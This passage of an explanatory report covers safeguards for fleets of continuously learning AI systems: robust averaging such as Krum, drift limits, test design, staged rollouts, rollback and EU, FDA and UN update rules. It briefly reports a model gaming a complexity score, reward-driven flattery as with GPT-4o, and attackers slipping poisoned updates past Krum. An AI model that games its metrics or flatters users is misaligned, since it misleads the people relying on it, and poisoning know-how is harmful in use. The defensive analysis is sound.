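It then applies only the proposal with the lowest score. The guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 robots, where f is the number of bad ones, so a group of ten can tolerate three.

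Suppose seven healthy robots propose changes of about 0.1 to one weight and three faulty ones propose 5. The server uses Krum, which scores each proposal by adding up the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours, then picks the proposal with the lowest score. A healthy proposal's five nearest neighbours are all healthy, so its score is close to zero. A faulty proposal has only two faulty neighbours, so its other three are healthy proposals about 4.9 away, and its score is 3 × 4.9², or about 72. Krum picks a healthy proposal.

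If seven of the ten robots have the camera fault that makes wet boxes look dry, the same calculation picks a faulty proposal and treats the other three robots as outliers. A method that uses only the proposals can't avoid this, because its only evidence is how well they agree.

Krum is now mainly a historical starting point and a baseline for newer methods. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can get past it by keeping their changes within the normal spread of honest ones. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that robust averaging methods can fail in realistic cases without any attacker. It also proved that small distortions can add up over many rounds even if the method limits each one. Its alternative limits how far any proposal can move the average and takes each contributor's earlier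 proposals into account.

Robust averaging can also discard useful knowledge. If nine robots work in ordinary warehouses and the tenth works in a freezer, the tenth will often propose different weight changes for good reasons. AgiBot's fleets couldn't use Krum directly, because their robots upload whole episodes and the central learner calculates the weight changes.

### Keeping the learner close to something trusted

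Taking smaller learning steps reduces the loop gain, much as the penalty in Hardt's model does, but it also slows correction. If each update closes 10% of the gap between the current policy and the right one, closing 90% of the initial gap takes 22 updates.

Limiting the size of each update doesn't protect against a constant push in the wrong direction. Suppose a reward slightly favours flattery, and a limit allows each update to increase it by no more than 1%. After 200 updates, flattery can still be 7.3 times its original level. With an update every five hours, that takes six weeks. A company can prevent this by also limiting how far the model can move in total from a trusted checkpoint. But it has to replace that checkpoint from time to time, or the limit will eventually block useful changes too.

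Older data can limit how far a policy changes, as the demonstrations did for *SOP*'s robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead describes keeping only a rolling window of recent successes. A wrongly labelled success therefore drops out after a while, but so does a good example of a rare situation. Keeping a small, permanent set of carefully checked records alongside the window would preserve some of these rare examples.

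That robot system finds past successes that resemble a new failure by comparing pictures with a deliberately frozen copy of the policy's vision network. If the copy kept learning, the same two pictures might count as similar one day and different the next.

Fixed tests are useful for the same reason, provided the loop can't influence them. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because this improves a complexity score. A score used in training is therefore a poor test of the result. The test cases also have to stay out of the training data and the agents' shared notes.

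Frequent releases need better tests than rare ones. Suppose a test lets through 5% of bad checkpoints and the learner produces one bad checkpoint a day. The chance that at least one gets through within 30 days is 79%. The same test would be much more acceptable for a company that releases one model a year.

Tests also go out of date as the world changes. Reid and colleagues recommend updating them regularly and measuring how far an agent has moved from an internal baseline. If staff keep running the old tests alongside the new ones, they can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse policy or a harder test. Neither the old nor the new tests help with a quality that nobody measures, as was the case with flattery before the GPT-4o update.

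### Why rare faults pass small trials

A staged release limits how many machines a bad update can reach, as the earlier calculation with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 machines showed. But a first stage without problems may be weak evidence that the update is safe.

If a harmful event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for large n is

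p ≈ 3/n

If a robot packs 120 phones without a failure, its true failure rate could therefore be as high as 2.5%. That may be good enough for packing phones. The table applies the rule to a fleet that drives two million miles a week, which was the regulator's estimate for Waymo in 2025.

| Event rate to rule out | Miles needed without an event | Time with 5% of the fleet | Time with the whole fleet |
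|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 1 day |
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 30 weeks | 11 days |
| 1 in 10 million miles | 30 million | Nearly 6 years | 15 weeks |

A week-long trial on 5% of the fleet will catch common faults, but it could easily miss one like the school-bus error. The rule also assumes that events are independent, but the construction-zone events clustered on particular days. A trial can therefore cover many miles without including a day when the fault appears.

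A company can also compare machines that have the update with a group that doesn't. This helps separate the effect of the update from that of weather or holidays, but it needs even more data. Suppose the old software causes one event per million miles and the new software causes two. Each group would have to drive about 23 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With half the fleet in each group, this would take about five months.

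Some faults appear only when most of the fleet has the update. A new cruise control might make each car brake slightly harder than the one in front. If only one car in ten has it, several of them will rarely drive in a row, so the slowdown has little chance to grow. A new rule that makes cars ask for human help more often could also pass a small trial, because operators can easily answer the extra requests from a few cars. Simulations and stress tests are better suited to finding these faults. Reid and colleagues suggest injecting delayed replies, missing agents and corrupted results into a complete system to see whether it recovers.

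Comparison groups are also less reliable if both supply data to the same learner. If the updated robots produce bad records and both groups then receive a checkpoint trained on them, the comparison no longer shows how much harm the update did.

### Automatic rollback

Software can return a fleet to its previous checkpoint as soon as a monitored rate crosses a threshold, without waiting for people to meet and decide. But the more rates it monitors, the more false alarms it will raise. With 20 independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Requiring a larger change before the software responds reduces false alarms, but real faults then take longer to detect.

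Restoring an earlier version can also fail. Knight Capital's old code misread a new signal, Cloudflare's system would have rebuilt the bad file if left running, and many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled couldn't stay on long enough to download a replacement. These cases suggest testing the earlier version on current inputs, pausing the learner before restoring that version, and keeping a working copy on each machine.

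Rolling back an AI system can't undo the actions it has already taken. For purchases between companies' agents, Reid and colleagues propose a clearance period in which the people responsible can cancel a deal before it becomes final. This may delay a company that urgently needs parts, and a longer period gives people more chances to place orders they don't intend to keep.

### Different models in one fleet

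A single bad update affects fewer machines if the fleet runs several different models. Suppose every update has a 1% chance of disabling the machines that receive it. With one model, there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet stops. With three independent models, each on a third of the fleet, there is about a 3% chance that one third stops but only a one-in-a-million chance that everything stops. The average number of stopped machines is the same in both cases, so variety mainly protects against losing the whole fleet at once. That protection matters much more for ambulances than for laundry-folding robots.

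Splitting the robots into separate groups slows shared learning. In the phone-packaging trials, training with 96 robots led to 98.3% success, while training with 32 led to 92.5%. If the company split its 96 robots into three groups that shared nothing, each group's policy might fail about four times as often as one trained with all 96. The groups could share their records and still train separate models, but then a bad record could affect all three.

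Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents that searched for the imaginary contact list also came from different companies. An easier way to add variety is to leave part of the fleet on an older, well-tested checkpoint. Those machines won't have any faults the new checkpoint introduced, but they will keep any that it fixed.

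### When a slower update does more harm

Old faults stay in service for as long as testing lasts. The security company and the network operator in the previous section had good reason to send out new files quickly, because attackers can act while a trial is still running. Slower releases also leave the learner with older data, which Jackson and colleagues consider a risk in itself.

The trade-off depends on two quantities. A trial is worth its delay if

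chance of a new fault × chance that the trial catches it × harm prevented > daily harm from the old fault × days of delay

Suppose a known fault causes one accident a day across the fleet, and the repair is ready. A two-week trial would allow 14 more accidents. The company estimates a 2% chance that the repair contains a new fault, which would cause 100 similar accidents if it reached every machine. If the trial catches such a fault nine times out of ten, it prevents an average of 1.8 accidents, so the company should release the repair at once. If the new fault could cause 10,000 accidents, the trial prevents an average of 180, so the company should run the trial first.

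Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. The case for updating quickly is strongest when the old fault is serious, the repair changes very little, and any new harm would show up quickly and be easy to undo. Bad suggestions from a model in a text editor, for example, are often easy to notice and undo. Caution makes more sense when an update changes behaviour in many situations, or when the harm is permanent or takes months to appear. A routine update that makes robots 1% faster rarely justifies much risk.

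Companies can sometimes avoid the choice by restricting the machines first and updating them later, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into deep water. The restriction made the service less useful, but it gave the engineers time to work on the update.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, a category that includes software for judging whether people can repay a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will affect the systems' later inputs. They must also address such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

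Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act would clearly cover the bank whose predictions raised its customers' default rate. Its application to warehouse robots that stop collecting data on heavy boxes is less clear, because the Act doesn't define bias. The provision also sets no limit on loop gain and names no test for it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. Ordinary chatbots and code editors generally aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15(4) wouldn't normally cover a case like GPT-4o's flattery.

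These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The amendment moves machinery, including industrial robots, out of the Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars also have their own approval rules.

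A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. A company could therefore update such a system every five hours without a new assessment if each update stays within the approved plan. But it is hard to describe in advance what a large network will learn from data that don't exist yet.

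The amendment also exempts types of high-risk system that are on the market before the new dates, until their design changes significantly. That could give a company a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would remove a fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. It published final guidance in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can avoid a new submission for each significant change, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The law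 firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

For example, a maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A version that also diagnosed fractures would be outside the plan.

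UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it. The United States doesn't apply it, so it didn't govern Waymo's recalls there. Manufacturers need an approved system for managing updates, and they must check whether an update affects any feature that the authorities have approved. If it does, they may need further approval before releasing it. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to "restore systems to their previous version" or enter a safe state. That requirement wouldn't help if an update installed correctly but made the vehicle drive worse.

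These rules can slow the loop because a change outside the approved limits needs a new review. But none of them sets a minimum cycle time or limits how many updates a company may release in a day. The EU and US plans allow very fast updates within the approved limits, so the effect depends largely on how strictly assessors examine the original plan.

All three sets of rules deal with one company's product at a time. If agents from many companies share a faulty tool or note, several operators may need to stop and roll back their systems together. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has convened the operators to agree on how to do this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting a shared system caused losses.
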